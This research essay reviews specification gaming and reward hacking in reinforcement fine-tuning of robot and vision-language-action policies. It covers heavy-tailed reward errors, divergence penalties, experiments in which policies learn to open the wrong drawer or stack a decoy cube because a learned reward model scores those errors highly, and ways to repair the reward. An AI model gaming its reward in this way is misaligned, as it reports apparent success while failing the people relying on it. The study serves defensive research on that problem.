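*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies rewards of the form $R = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of an outcome and $X$ is the error. It examines heavy-tailed errors, which are occasionally enormous. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds a threshold falls more slowly than any exponential as the threshold rises.

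Their result follows from the bound above. Suppose the reward exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$ under the starting policy, and fine-tuning raises this to $1/t$. At a threshold of 1,000, one such episode in a thousand adds more than 1 to the average reward, and the divergence is about 0.013 nats. At a threshold of a million, the gain is at least as large, but the divergence is only about 0.00003 nats. The divergence falls because, although extreme rewards become rarer as the threshold rises, each one adds so much more to the average that fewer are enough for the same gain.

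With a heavy-tailed reward, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and almost no divergence from the starting policy. If the heavy tail comes from the error in the proxy and the true value has a light tail, these policies are no more useful than the starting policy. The proof for policies assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, and that the reward depends only on the final state. These assumptions fit a language model, which adds tokens to a text, better than they fit a robot handling objects that may slip. The proof also shows only that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues write that the actual outcome depends on the training process.

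They also show that if the error and the true value are independent and both have light tails, and the true value has no upper limit, the best policy's true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens. Independence is a strong assumption, and they think real reward models violate it. An exploit typically raises the score because of what it does to the outcome, as when a robot blocks the camera's view of an object it has failed to grasp.

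Kwa and colleagues checked whether two public language-model reward models produce heavy-tailed scores, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring text in 1% of answers would have required about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. A stronger search might find texts that score higher, but heavy tails don't seem to explain the declining quality that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues attribute that decline to dependence between error and true value.

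The theorem often doesn't apply to robot rewards because they have a fixed range. Success classifiers and many progress models return a number from 0 to 1. If the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and 1, the tilt can multiply the odds of any behavior by at most $e^{1/\beta}$. At a β of 0.25, this is a factor of 55, which would raise the probability of a one-in-a-million exploit to about one in 18,000. But the same penalty would allow an exploit with a base rate of 14% to reach 90%. Heavy tails are more plausible for hand-written rewards based on speed or contact force in a simulator, where a physics error could produce a huge value. Clipping the reward removes this problem but also hides real differences above the limit.

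### Penalizing changes in the states a policy visits

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) changes both what the penalty compares and how it measures the difference. Its penalty compares occupancy measures, which describe how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, with less weight on later steps. This is appealing for robots because a state can include which drawer is open, whereas an action specifies only how the arm moves.

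Their measure is the chi-squared divergence. With $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ as the two occupancy measures, it is

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\big(\mu_\pi(s,a) - \mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\big)^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}.$$

The chi-squared penalty punishes rare behavior far more heavily than KL does. If the shares in the earlier table were shares of visited states, going from one in a million to 90% would give a chi-squared divergence of 810,000, compared with 12.1 nats of KL. Going from 14% to 25% would give only 0.10. The chi-squared penalty is therefore much better at suppressing states the starting policy hardly ever visits, but it still does little to discourage choosing the wrong drawer.

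Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation $r$ on the states and actions of the starting policy. They prove that optimizing the proxy minus a penalty of this kind gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward, and that a stronger correlation requires less of a penalty. A short calculation shows why. Write $\Delta V$ and $\Delta R$ for the changes in average true and proxy reward, and $\sigma_V$ and $\sigma_R$ for their standard deviations under the starting policy. The part of the true reward that the proxy doesn't track can fall, but only as far as the change in visited states allows:

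$$\frac{\Delta V}{\sigma_V} \;\ge\; r\,\frac{\Delta R}{\sigma_R} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}.$$

With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 0.4 standard deviations and a chi-squared divergence of 0.25, the true reward must rise by at least 0.02 standard deviations. The guarantee disappears quickly as the policy moves farther from the starting policy. It also depends on an accurate estimate of the correlation, which a developer can get only by measuring the true reward on some of the starting policy's episodes.

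Laidlaw and colleagues estimated the divergence by training a second network to distinguish the states visited by the two policies. They tested the method on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and language-model training. In all four, penalizing changes in visited states gave a higher true reward than penalizing changes in actions, and the chi-squared penalty was less sensitive to its weight than the KL penalty was. None of these tests involved a robot arm. The network would also have to detect the difference that matters, such as which of two similar drawers is open.

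Their definition of reward hacking is narrower than specification gaming as described earlier, because it requires the true reward to fall below that of the starting policy. If the true reward counts only successes, a robot that opens both the right and the wrong drawer more often than before may not meet this definition. A guarantee that the true reward won't fall below its starting level therefore doesn't rule out a particular exploit becoming more common.

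Replacing KL with another measure can also permit more specification gaming. Cohen and colleagues consider total variation distance, which measures how much probability moves, regardless of how rare an action was before. Under a limit on this distance, the best policy raises the probability only of actions that maximize the proxy reward. KL at least guarantees that an outcome with zero probability under the starting policy stays impossible.

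### Continuous robot actions

The tilt and the bound also hold for continuous actions, with probability densities in place of probabilities. However, divergence measures how easily one could distinguish two policies by their commands, which can have little to do with what happens to the objects.

Suppose a policy's gripper targets vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 millimeter, and fine-tuning shifts every target by 1 millimeter in the same direction. Each decision then adds 0.5 nats of KL divergence, so 75 decisions add 37.5 nats. The robot may well grasp the same object just as reliably, yet its KL divergence from the starting policy is about three times what the one-in-a-million exploit requires. Small changes can also produce a large KL divergence in policies with discrete actions. If OpenVLA gives one motor command a probability of 99% and the neighboring command 0.5%, always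 choosing the neighbor adds 5.3 nats, although the command changes by only 1/256 of its range.

Making a policy more precise also adds a lot of KL divergence. Halving its random variation adds about 0.32 nats per decision for each dimension of the command. Over 75 decisions, that is about 24 nats per dimension, or about 167 nats for a seven-dimensional command. Going from 17% to 90% success could in principle take only 1.3 nats, but the policy would have to select just the combinations of small errors that happen to succeed. A policy that simply becomes steadier diverges far more. A penalty strong enough to discourage an exploit that needs little divergence might therefore also prevent a robot from learning to insert a peg.

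Choosing another object can require much less divergence. If the starting policy approaches each of two drawers half the time, always approaching the wrong one requires at least 0.7 nats. The rise from 14% to 25% requires at least 0.04 nats, less than a tenth of the divergence produced by the single 1-millimeter shift in one decision. Total divergence is therefore a poor warning sign for this kind of gaming. Luo and colleagues found that policies trained on a reward that increased wrong-object failures ended about as far from their starting policy as policies trained on rewards that didn't.

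With a diffusion decoder, a KL penalty may overstate how much the robot's actions have changed. *FDPP* (Chen et al.) applies the penalty to every denoising step, but two denoising processes can differ along the way and still produce nearly the same movement. The β values in the table refer to the divergence of the actions themselves, so developers can't transfer them directly to such a penalty.

The tilt predicts a real policy's behavior best when training can only reweight existing behavior. In one setup, Luo and colleagues froze the diffusion decoder and trained a selector to choose among 24 fixed noise sequences. On the drawer task, the tilt gives the exact optimum for this selector under a KL penalty, apart from errors in estimating the rewards and outcomes. When they fine-tuned the entire decoder, the tilt was only a first approximation, because training can also create behavior absent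 from the starting policy's recorded attempts.

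## Exploits that the pretrained policy already performs sometimes

If a pretrained policy already performs an exploit in, say, one episode out of seven, a small divergence from that policy is enough to make the exploit much more common. The case for pretraining assumes that exploits lie far from the demonstrations, which is false for such a policy. Luo and colleagues studied this situation in an October 2026 preprint on wrong-object failures, in which the robot opens the wrong drawer or stacks the wrong cube.

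### Training on a reward that accepts the wrong drawer

In the main experiment, a simulated arm faces a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open, and the task is to open the middle one. An attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the robot fails the task and pulls the upper drawer open more than 20 millimeters further. These labels come from the simulator and don't depend on any reward model.

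Luo and colleagues used diffusion policies built for a single task, which allowed them to repeat every training run several times. These policies are much simpler than VLA policies because they generate actions from camera images and the robot's state and take no instruction as input. The starting policy had finished imitation training on 167 drawer demonstrations. It succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and had a wrong-object failure in 14.1%. It accomplished little in most of the remaining attempts.

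The reward came from Robometer, which received eight camera images of each attempt and estimated the probability of success at the last one. PPO then updated all of the roughly 250 million parameters of the denoising network, in 40 iterations of 126 attempts each. As a control, the researchers trained the same starting policy on the simulator's own measurement of how far the middle drawer was open. They also tried RoboReward-8B, a reward model that rates attempts from 1 to 5, and Robometer's published recipe, which adds up progress scores until the model detects success. They evaluated every final policy on the same 512 random seeds:

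| Reward | Training runs | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator's measurement | 5 | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| Robometer's published recipe | 3 | +5.7 points | +11.1 points |

Wrong-object failures rose by at least 9 points in all five Robometer runs, and in none of the five control runs did they rise by more than about 4. Each change is uncertain by three to five points, but three additional runs per reward showed the same pattern.

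The success rate also overstates how well the Robometer policies perform, because it counts attempts that open the upper drawer as well as the middle one. Over all eight Robometer runs, success rose by 10.0 points, but about half of that gain came from attempts that also opened the upper drawer. Successes that left the upper drawer closed rose by 4.8 points, compared with 10.8 points in the control runs.

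Luo and colleagues also tested a second starting policy in a different drawer scene. Across five Robometer runs, they compared each evaluation attempt before training with the attempt from the same seed after training. Of the attempts that were ordinary failures before training, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes. Training therefore mostly replaced fumbling with competent movements, some of which were directed at the wrong drawer.

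This second policy is weaker evidence about pretraining because earlier training had exposed it to both reward models. Its wrong-object failures rose by only 3.8 points, and they fell by 1.6 points when it trained on the simulator's measurement.

The problem also appeared on a physical robot. The researchers ran the first starting policy and three trained policies per reward, without further training, on a Franka arm in front of a cabinet that matched the simulated one. Over 120 trials per condition, the wrong-object rate was 8.3% for the starting policy, 24.2% after Robometer training and 10.0% after training on the simulator's measurement. The size of the difference in wrong-object rate between the two rewards is uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points, but each of the three Robometer policies had more wrong-object failures than any of the three trained on the simulator's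 measurement. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the simulator's measurement.

Wrong-object failures are ordinary mistakes rather than bizarre exploits like flipping a brick, and defenders of pretraining could fairly say they never promised protection against those. They could also point out that the trained policies failed less often overall. Whether that makes the policies better depends on how much harm each failure does, since a robot that brings someone the wrong medicine may do more harm than one that drops the box.

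The experiment also makes the mistake easy, because the starting policy was weak and a partly open drawer is probably easier to pull. I would not expect a good VLA policy to start with a wrong-object rate of 14% on a task this simple.

### Why the usual checks miss the problem

Developers commonly check a reward model by measuring how well its scores agree with known labels and by testing whether a policy trained on it succeeds more often. Wu and colleagues, for example, did both. Robometer passes both checks on the drawer task.

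The first check often uses a statistic called AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A coin toss would give 0.5. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer reached 0.850. But this figure is an average over two kinds of failure. Robometer scored successes above ordinary failures 91.4% of the time and above wrong-object failures only 53.9% of the time. Since 17% of the failures were wrong-object failures, the total is

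$$0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 \approx 0.85.$$

A reward model can look accurate because most failures are easy to recognize. During training, the failures it can't recognize become a larger share of the total.

Luo and colleagues rescored the same images with different instructions to test whether Robometer's scores depend on which drawer the instruction names. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, all scores fell to nearly zero. When it was to open the top drawer, attempts that had opened the middle drawer still averaged 0.75, and attempts that had opened the top drawer averaged only 0.60. The scores evidently depend on whether a drawer is opening but hardly on which one. RoboReward-8B had the same weakness.

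This is surprising because Robometer was trained to reject the wrong task. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes giving the model two videos of different tasks and the instruction for one of them. The model had to choose the matching video and was trained to predict zero progress for the other. In half of these pairs, both videos came from the same dataset, so that the model couldn't rely on differences in the background. In scenes it hadn't encountered during training, it chose correctly in 97.6% of comparisons between different tasks.

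Two randomly chosen tasks usually differ in more than the object, though, so a model can distinguish stirring a pot from opening a drawer without learning what "middle" means. Luo and colleagues recommend training reward models on failures in which the robot performs the same action on another object in the same scene. That would address the cause, but it would require collecting such failures for the kinds of objects the robot will handle.

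### Predicting which failures become more common

Luo and colleagues explain their results with a simple rule. An outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than that of the attempts it can replace. The rule follows from the exponential tilt, the best policy under a KL penalty, and it is the same condition that Shapira and colleagues found for sycophancy. If the penalty is strong, so that the policy changes only a little, the probability $p(c)$ of an outcome $c$ changes according to

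$$\frac{d \ln p(c)}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathbb{E}[R \mid c] - \mathbb{E}[R].$$

Both averages are over the starting policy's attempts, and $1/\beta$ grows as the penalty weakens. On the drawer task, Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64, wrong-object failures 0.61, and all attempts together 0.32. Ordinary failures must therefore have averaged about 0.18. Successes and wrong-object failures both scored far above the overall average, so both were bound to become more common.

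We can roughly estimate the effect by assuming that every attempt earns the average score for its outcome. With a β of 0.5, the tilt would raise success from 17% to 30% and wrong-object failures from 14% to 23%. With a β of 2, it would raise them to only 20% and 16%. The stronger penalty shrinks both increases by roughly the same proportion.

A better estimate came from reweighting the starting policy's 512 actual attempts until their average reward had risen as much as it did in training. This estimate predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-object failures. The measured increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points. The estimate correctly predicted that both would rise but underestimated the increase in wrong-object failures, perhaps because training also created new behavior.

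By the same rule, pretraining would help if the starting policy were already competent, because the exploit would have few bad attempts to replace. If the policy succeeded in 90% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 1%, with the same average scores as before, the average over all attempts would be about 0.60. A wrong-object failure, at 0.61, would then have almost no advantage.

This protection disappears if the exploit scores higher than success. On videos of the physical robot, Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.59 and successes only 0.34, although these averages come from 10 and 13 attempts, respectively. With scores like these, even a policy that usually succeeded would gain reward by opening the wrong drawer more often. Developers also mostly use reward training on policies that are not yet competent, so training can replace many failures with the exploit.

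### Predictions on a stacking task

In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, next to a decoy cube that was either blue or nearly the same red. The starting policy had learned from 48 demonstrations, and half of them showed the exploit of stacking the decoy. This severely violates the premise that exploits lie far from the demonstrations.

Which outcomes can replace each other is different in this task. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so whenever it stacked the decoy, it gave up a chance to stack the target. Luo and colleagues therefore compared the decoy's score with the target's instead of the average over all attempts. Robometer happened to score stacks higher when the cube came from the second of the two positions. From this the researchers derived predictions for three arrangements, which they fixed before training:

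| Arrangement | Predicted effect | Wrong cube before training | Wrong cube after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy in the second position, nearly red | More wrong-object stacks | 20% | 69% |
| Target in the second position, decoy nearly red | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| Decoy in the second position, nearly red or blue | No increase | 18% | 0% |

Success rose to 88% in the second arrangement and 84% in the third. When the researchers trained on the true outcome in the first arrangement, wrong-object stacks disappeared there too, so the task was learnable.

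The first two arrangements differ only in which cube stands where. The starting policy, reward model and training method were the same, but training eliminated the exploit in one arrangement and made it the most common outcome in the other. A developer who tested only the arrangement where the exploit disappeared would have concluded that the reward was safe.

The third prediction required more judgment. With the blue decoy, Robometer's score depended more on which cube the robot stacked than on its position. The researchers assumed that the policy would choose one position for both decoy colors, based on the average score across both. Without this assumption, the tilt predicts that the target would become less likely relative to the nearly red decoy. They made the prediction in advance, so they can't have fitted it to the result. But anyone who applies the rule to a new task has to work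 out which outcomes compete, and a mistake there could reverse the prediction.

Luo and colleagues turned the rule into a check that developers can run before training. Developers run the starting policy on the task, label each outcome, score every attempt with the proposed reward, and see whether wrong-object failures score higher than the attempts they can replace. The check needs 120 to 512 attempts, while one training run needs 5,040. A person can label the videos if there is no simulator.

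The check gave the right answer in all nine studies where the researchers applied it, and they ran it before training in seven of them. All nine used the same two tasks, so they amount to fewer than nine independent tests. The check can catch only failures that someone thinks to label and that occur while the developer is watching. An exploit that a policy performs once in 10,000 attempts has only about a 5% chance of appearing in a sample of 512.

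### Whether keeping the policy close helps

The main training runs had no KL penalty for moving away from the starting policy. They used PPO's clipping and adjusted the learning rate so that each update changed the policy by about the same small amount. This is close to what several VLA methods do, including SimpleVLA-RL and FPO++. The drawer results are therefore direct evidence that a trust region doesn't prevent this kind of exploit, but they don't test whether a KL penalty would.

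How far the policies moved from their starting point still gives some evidence of what a penalty could achieve. Starting from the same policy, the runs trained on Robometer ended 2.46 nats per decision away, and the runs trained on the simulator's measurement ended 2.33 nats away. The distances are similar partly because every run used the same target for divergence per update. But wrong-object failures rose by 10.2 points in the Robometer runs and by 1.9 points in the simulator runs.

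At 2.46 nats per decision, measured over the denoising steps, an attempt of 75 decisions totals about 185 nats. The rise in wrong-object failures needs only about 0.04 nats, so a limit loose enough for ordinary learning would easily allow it too.

Another way to keep a policy close is to stop early. For the second starting policy, Luo and colleagues measured the averages over five Robometer runs at four points during training:

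| Training iteration | Divergence per decision | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 nats | +1.1 points | +0.7 points |
| 20 | 1.01 nats | +3.1 points | +2.0 points |
| 30 | 1.62 nats | +6.2 points | +2.7 points |
| 40 | 2.15 nats | +8.4 points | +3.8 points |

Wrong-object failures grew with distance at every step. The early changes are small compared with the uncertainty, which is about 3 points for the last wrong-object figure, but there is no sign of an initial phase in which only success improves. Stopping at iteration 20 would have avoided about half of the additional wrong-object failures but lost more than half of the additional successes.

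Changing the reward worked much better than keeping the policy closer to its starting point. The researchers trained a success classifier for the drawer task on 384 simulator-labeled attempts. When they multiplied Robometer's score by this classifier's estimate, the policy moved slightly farther from its starting point, to 2.38 nats per decision, but success rose by 15.5 points and wrong-object failures fell by 0.6 points.

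The experiments with a frozen decoder restricted the policy far more tightly, because training changed only which of 24 fixed noise sequences a selector chose for each attempt. The selector started by choosing all 24 equally often, so its divergence from that initial distribution could not exceed $\ln 24$, or about 3.2 nats for the whole attempt, even if it learned to always choose the same one.

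This did not prevent the exploit either. The experiments covered both tasks and two reward models, Robometer and the older LIV, which scores how well an image matches the instruction. Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of 29 combinations of training run and decoy color, including all five drawer runs with Robometer. In one of these, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts and successes fell from 12 to 4. A selector trained on the true outcome, choosing from the same 24 sequences, reached 54 successes and one wrong-object failure.

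So the frozen decoder could already both do the task well and exploit the reward well, and the reward determined which of these the selector learned. The drawer decoder came from the policy that had already trained on Robometer scores, which may have made the exploit easier to select. But the stacking decoder had learned only from demonstrations, and wrong-object failures still increased clearly in six of the 18 stacking combinations.

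Some of these runs included a KL penalty toward the starting selector, with a coefficient of 0.04, and four of the 11 clear increases came from them. Adding a KL penalty therefore does not by itself prevent these increases, but this penalty was weak. A selector that moved the full 3.2 nats would have received a penalty of only about 0.13, on a scale where rewards are measured in standard deviations. The other runs used an entropy bonus, which rewards the selector for continuing to vary its choices. Because the starting selector was uniform, this bonus has the same effect as a KL penalty toward that selector.

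I would like to see stronger penalties tested on the full policy, although the rule for small changes suggests they would also limit useful learning.

Luo and colleagues also didn't try a behavior-cloning term, which might do better on the drawer task. If the demonstrations show the robot reaching for the middle drawer in the same scene, continuing to imitate them favors that drawer over the upper one, whereas limiting divergence doesn't. But the same term would preserve the exploit in the stacking task, where half of the demonstrations show the wrong cube.

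### A VLA policy trained on a faulty reward

Liang and colleagues provide evidence from a VLA policy on a physical robot. They adapted π0, an earlier policy in the same series as π0.5, through about 40 minutes of training per task with latent-noise steering, which leaves the policy's weights frozen. They compared two reward models, Robometer and a smaller version of RoboReward. The reward model in use was also used to determine when an attempt had succeeded and should end.

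In the first task, the robot had to take a bowl out of a dish rack on a cluttered table. Before fine-tuning, the policy succeeded in 20% of trials, and one of its errors was moving the wrong object even though it reads an instruction. RoboReward frequently gave the highest rating to attempts in which the robot handled something other than the bowl. Over the training run, it reported success correctly 6 times and wrongly 45 times. Robometer reported success correctly 18 times and made no false reports.

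Success still rose to 55% with RoboReward, even though nearly nine out of ten of its reports of success were false. With Robometer, success reached 85%. The pretrained policy may have contributed to the improvement with RoboReward, and so may RoboReward's scores during the rest of each attempt.

In the second task, a two-stage toy version of cooking, the robot had to place corn in a pot and then put the lid on. Before fine-tuning, the policy often dropped the corn next to the pot. RoboReward often gave these attempts the highest rating, and the robot then moved on to the lid. After training on these ratings, the policy often dropped the corn in various parts of the dish rack, and its success rate was still 20%. With Robometer, the success rate reached 70%.

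A frozen VLA policy, trained for less than an hour, received reward for an error it already made. But Liang and colleagues don't report how often the robot dropped the corn beside the pot or handled the wrong object before and after training, so it is unclear whether these errors became more common. False reports of success also ended attempts early, which gave the policy less practice at the real task. This lost practice alone could explain part of the difference between the reward models. Each success rate comes from only 20 trials.

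Robometer had a perfect record in the bowl task but performed poorly on drawers, which suggests that its errors depend strongly on the scene. A bowl looks different from the other objects on a cluttered table, whereas two drawers of the same cabinet differ mainly in position. A developer can't infer from good results in one scene that a reward model will detect the relevant mistakes in another.

### Repairing the reward

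If the reward gives credit for moving the wrong object, one remedy is to remove that movement from the images. After each simulated attempt, Luo and colleagues returned every object that the instruction didn't name to its original place, leaving the robot and the named object where they were. They then rendered the images again and had Robometer score the new ones. If the robot had opened only the upper drawer, which the instruction didn't name, the new images showed that drawer closed and no progress on the task.

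Re-rendering the images requires no outcome labels and no change to Robometer. On the starting policy's drawer attempts, it lowered the average score for wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while the score for successes hardly changed. The check before training therefore predicted that wrong-object failures would no longer increase. Three training runs on the re-rendered images raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, about the same as training on the simulator's measurement. In the stacking arrangement where wrong-cube stacks had become dominant, they disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%.

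The improvement carried over to the physical robot, where policies trained in simulation on the re-rendered images had a wrong-object rate of 10.8%, compared with 24.2% for those trained on ordinary Robometer scores. The two groups had similar success rates.

To check that re-rendering the images wasn't responsible, the researchers repeated the procedure without moving any objects back. Wrong-object failures increased as before. They also tried a simpler rule that withheld all reward whenever an unnamed object moved by more than a millimeter. This failed on the drawer task because the starting policy had nudged another drawer that far in 85 of its 88 successes. Training on this rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

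These results are the strongest evidence that the reward caused the problem. The increase in wrong-object failures disappeared even though the starting policy, training method and number of attempts were the same, and no added constraint kept the policy closer to its demonstrations.

However, the repair needs a simulator that can restore the position of every object, so it can't correct the reward while a policy trains on a physical robot. It also requires a list of the objects the instruction names, and it doesn't correct the reward for a wrong action on a named object. Because the simulator returns unnamed objects to their places before scoring, the reward can't reflect damage to them. A robot that knocks over a glass on its way to the drawer gets the same score as one that leaves the glass standing.

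## Whether fine-tuning finds exploits the demonstrations do not contain

In the drawer experiments, the starting policy already opened the wrong drawer in one attempt out of seven. The argument that pretraining limits specification gaming is mostly about exploits that a policy almost never performs at first, such as flipping a brick to collect a reward meant for lifting it. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce behavior that the policy produces, so a rare enough exploit may never occur during training, however much reward it would earn.

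### The chance of encountering an exploit

If a policy performs an exploit with probability $e$ in each episode, the chance that it does so at least once in $N$ independent episodes is

$$1 - (1-e)^N.$$

Luo and colleagues trained each policy for 5,040 episodes, while Dong and colleagues ran perhaps eighty on physical robots. The table shows how these episode counts affect the chance of finding exploits of different rarity.

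| Base rate | Chance in 80 episodes | Chance in 5,040 episodes | Episodes for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 55% | nearly 100% | 69 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 99% | 693 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% | 40% | about 6,900 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.008% | 0.5% | about 693,000 |

If an exploit has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in each episode, it would never occur in 199 out of 200 training runs of 5,040 episodes. Even when an exploit occurs, the policy may not learn it. Suppose each occurrence makes the exploit 1.2 times as probable, in line with PPO's usual clipping range. Ignoring random variation, an exploit that starts at one in a thousand would reach only about 1.2% after 5,040 episodes, though its growth would be accelerating by then. An exploit that requires many unusual actions in a row could spread much faster, because PPO applies the clipping to each action separately.

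These numbers support the first position if the exploit is that rare, but developers usually can't verify its rarity. If an exploit doesn't appear in any of 512 test attempts, its base rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. At that rate, the policy would perform it about 30 times in 5,040 training episodes.

The calculation also covers only one exploit. If a reward has a thousand errors, and the policy would exploit each one once in a million episodes, the policy has a 99% chance of encountering at least one during the same training run. A learned reward model could plausibly have that many errors, since it has to score every image the robot can produce, while a simulator's success test probably has fewer.

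The base rate also depends on how the policy samples its actions during training. The higher temperature in SimpleVLA-RL can raise the probability of an unlikely action from one in a million to about one in 5,600. If an exploit requires one such action, and the policy has one chance per episode to take it, the probability of encountering the exploit in 5,040 episodes rises from 0.5% to 59%.

### Rewards for partial steps

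So far, the argument assumes that only the complete exploit earns a reward. If the exploit consists of four unusual steps, and the policy takes each one about once in 32 opportunities, it performs all four about once in a million episodes. But if each step earns a little reward, the policy does not have to complete the whole sequence before training reinforces part of it. It takes the first step in about 158 of 5,040 episodes, and training makes that step more common. The second step then follows in about one out of 32 episodes that contain the first, and the later steps are learned the same way. A policy can therefore learn behavior that it would almost certainly never have sampled at the start.

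The arm probably learned to flip the Lego brick gradually. Even a slight tilt raises the brick's bottom face, which earned a little reward, so a complete flip didn't have to happen by accident first.

Dense rewards are popular because they give policies credit for partial progress, which helps them learn the real task. Li, Zuo and colleagues applied SimpleVLA-RL to OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, without first training it on demonstrations of the tasks. The model never succeeded on any of five simulated tasks, before or after reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 for success and 0 otherwise, so every attempt scored zero and the policy had nothing to learn from.

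*RL Bootstrapping of OpenVLA-OFT for a Novel Robot Embodiment* (2026) describes training the same model for a new type of robot, also without demonstrations but with dense rewards from a simulator. The policy reached an average of 53.5% on one benchmark. The paper concludes that dense rewards are needed to get started without demonstrations, but the two experiments also used different tasks and robots, which may have contributed to the difference in results.

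A learned reward can have the same effect even if the policy receives it only at the end of an episode. With Robometer, an attempt that scores 0.3 gets more reinforcement than one that scores 0.2, even if both are failures. A classifier that only accepts or rejects would reward an attempt only if it crosses the threshold.

Partial rewards don't always lead toward an exploit. If they track task progress accurately, the policy may become good at the task before it finds anything else that scores well. They are dangerous when a series of errors begins near the policy's current behavior and each step scores slightly better than the last. Training the same pretrained policy on sparse and dense versions of one faulty reward would show how much this matters for robots.

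### A policy that learned to push

SimpleVLA-RL also provides the clearest example of a VLA policy learning something its demonstrations didn't contain. In one simulated task, the robot had to move a can next to a pot. Every demonstration showed it grasping the can, carrying it over and putting it down. After reinforcement learning, the policy pushed the can into place instead. The same thing happened in tasks that required placing one object to the left or right of another. Li, Zuo and colleagues call this "pushcut", short for "push-driven shortcut".

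The reward depended only on whether the simulator counted the task as complete, so a successful push earned as much as a successful grasp. The paper doesn't give the exact conditions for success, but they evidently didn't require the robot to grasp or lift the object.

They regard pushing as a more efficient solution, and that seems right for the task as they describe it. The can was supposed to end up next to the pot, and it did. This isn't specification gaming under the definition of Krakovna and colleagues, because the policy achieved the intended outcome. It would be gaming if the designers had also wanted the robot to lift the can, perhaps because a real can might be open, but had not included this in the test. The reward would have been identical, and the policy could have learned the same pushing behavior.

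Pushcut is therefore better evidence about discovery than about gaming. It shows that a policy can learn a strategy that none of its demonstrations contain, at least without a KL penalty, which SimpleVLA-RL had removed. A KL penalty might have kept pushing rare, because the optimal policy under such a penalty keeps equally rewarded behaviors in their original proportions.

Behavior that is absent from the demonstrations can still be common in the starting policy's attempts. After imitation training on 1,000 demonstrations, the policy moved the can successfully only 28.1% of the time. Some of its failed grasps may have nudged the can toward the pot, and a few of those nudges may have succeeded. If so, reinforcement learning only had to make them more frequent. Li, Zuo and colleagues don't report how often the policy pushed objects before or after training, so pushcut doesn't show that the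 policy discovered a behavior that was extremely rare in its starting attempts.

A behavior-cloning term may not prevent such discoveries either. Policies that Wang, Xiang and colleagues trained with such a term had shorter trajectories than policies trained only by imitation, possibly because they found better strategies than the demonstrated ones.

### How discovery depends on the starting policy

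Li, Zuo and colleagues also compared policies that had learned from different numbers of demonstrations before reinforcement learning. The table shows success rates before and after reinforcement learning.

| Demonstrations per task | Average of five tasks | Moving the can | Picking up two bottles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| 100 | 7.3% → 25.4% | 9.4% → 51.6% | 1.2% → 4.3% |
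| 1,000 | 28.2% → 50.4% | 28.1% → 61.2% | 29.7% → 68.3% |

The paper concludes that reinforcement learning gains little unless the starting policy has a minimum level of competence. The same should apply to an exploit that earns reward only when complete, since training treats it like any other success. On a task that required picking up two bottles, training raised the success rate only from 1.2% to 4.3%. This result is some of the best evidence that a policy can't easily learn what it rarely does, and a one-in-a-million exploit would start out about 12,000 times rarer.

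The comparison has limits, because an exploit may be much easier to learn than coordinating two arms. Starting frequency also isn't the only thing that matters. The can task started at 9.4% and improved far more than its higher starting point alone would suggest, but a task in which the robot places a phone on a stand started at 10.1% and reached only 18.8%.

The number of demonstrations can also matter less than the success rate they produce. A policy that has seen very few can still learn a great deal from reward if it already succeeds in about half its attempts. On another set of simulated benchmarks, fine-tuning on reward raised the average success rate from 48.9% to 96.9% for policies that had seen one demonstration per task, and from 91.0% to 99.1% for policies that had seen 50.

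The policy's competence may also affect how strongly training reinforces a rare exploit. SimpleVLA-RL samples eight attempts at each scenario, discards the group if all succeed or all fail, and otherwise scores each attempt relative to the rest of its group. A lone success among seven failures counts about seven times as much as each success in a group with only one failure. Training therefore reinforces an attempt that the success test wrongly accepts much more strongly in a scenario where the policy usually fails than in one it has nearly mastered.

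### Looking for exploits in other robot policies

Few documented cases show a demonstration-pretrained robot policy discovering a degenerate exploit, and clear examples of one exploiting errors in a simulator's physics are especially hard to find. *RL Bootstrapping of OpenVLA-OFT for a Novel Robot Embodiment* also mentions a shortcut similar to pushcut. The paper describes it as a sign that the policy was genuinely adapting to the reward, but also as a reason to improve the reward near the goal. The policy had no demonstrations from its new robot, so the case provides little evidence about how well such demonstrations would have guarded against the shortcut.

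Gumbsch and colleagues' nut-assembly policy collected reward without ever completing the task. The error it exploited may have been close to the demonstrated behavior, because its judge also accepted some unfinished demonstrations. Wrong-drawer openings were already common when fine-tuning began.

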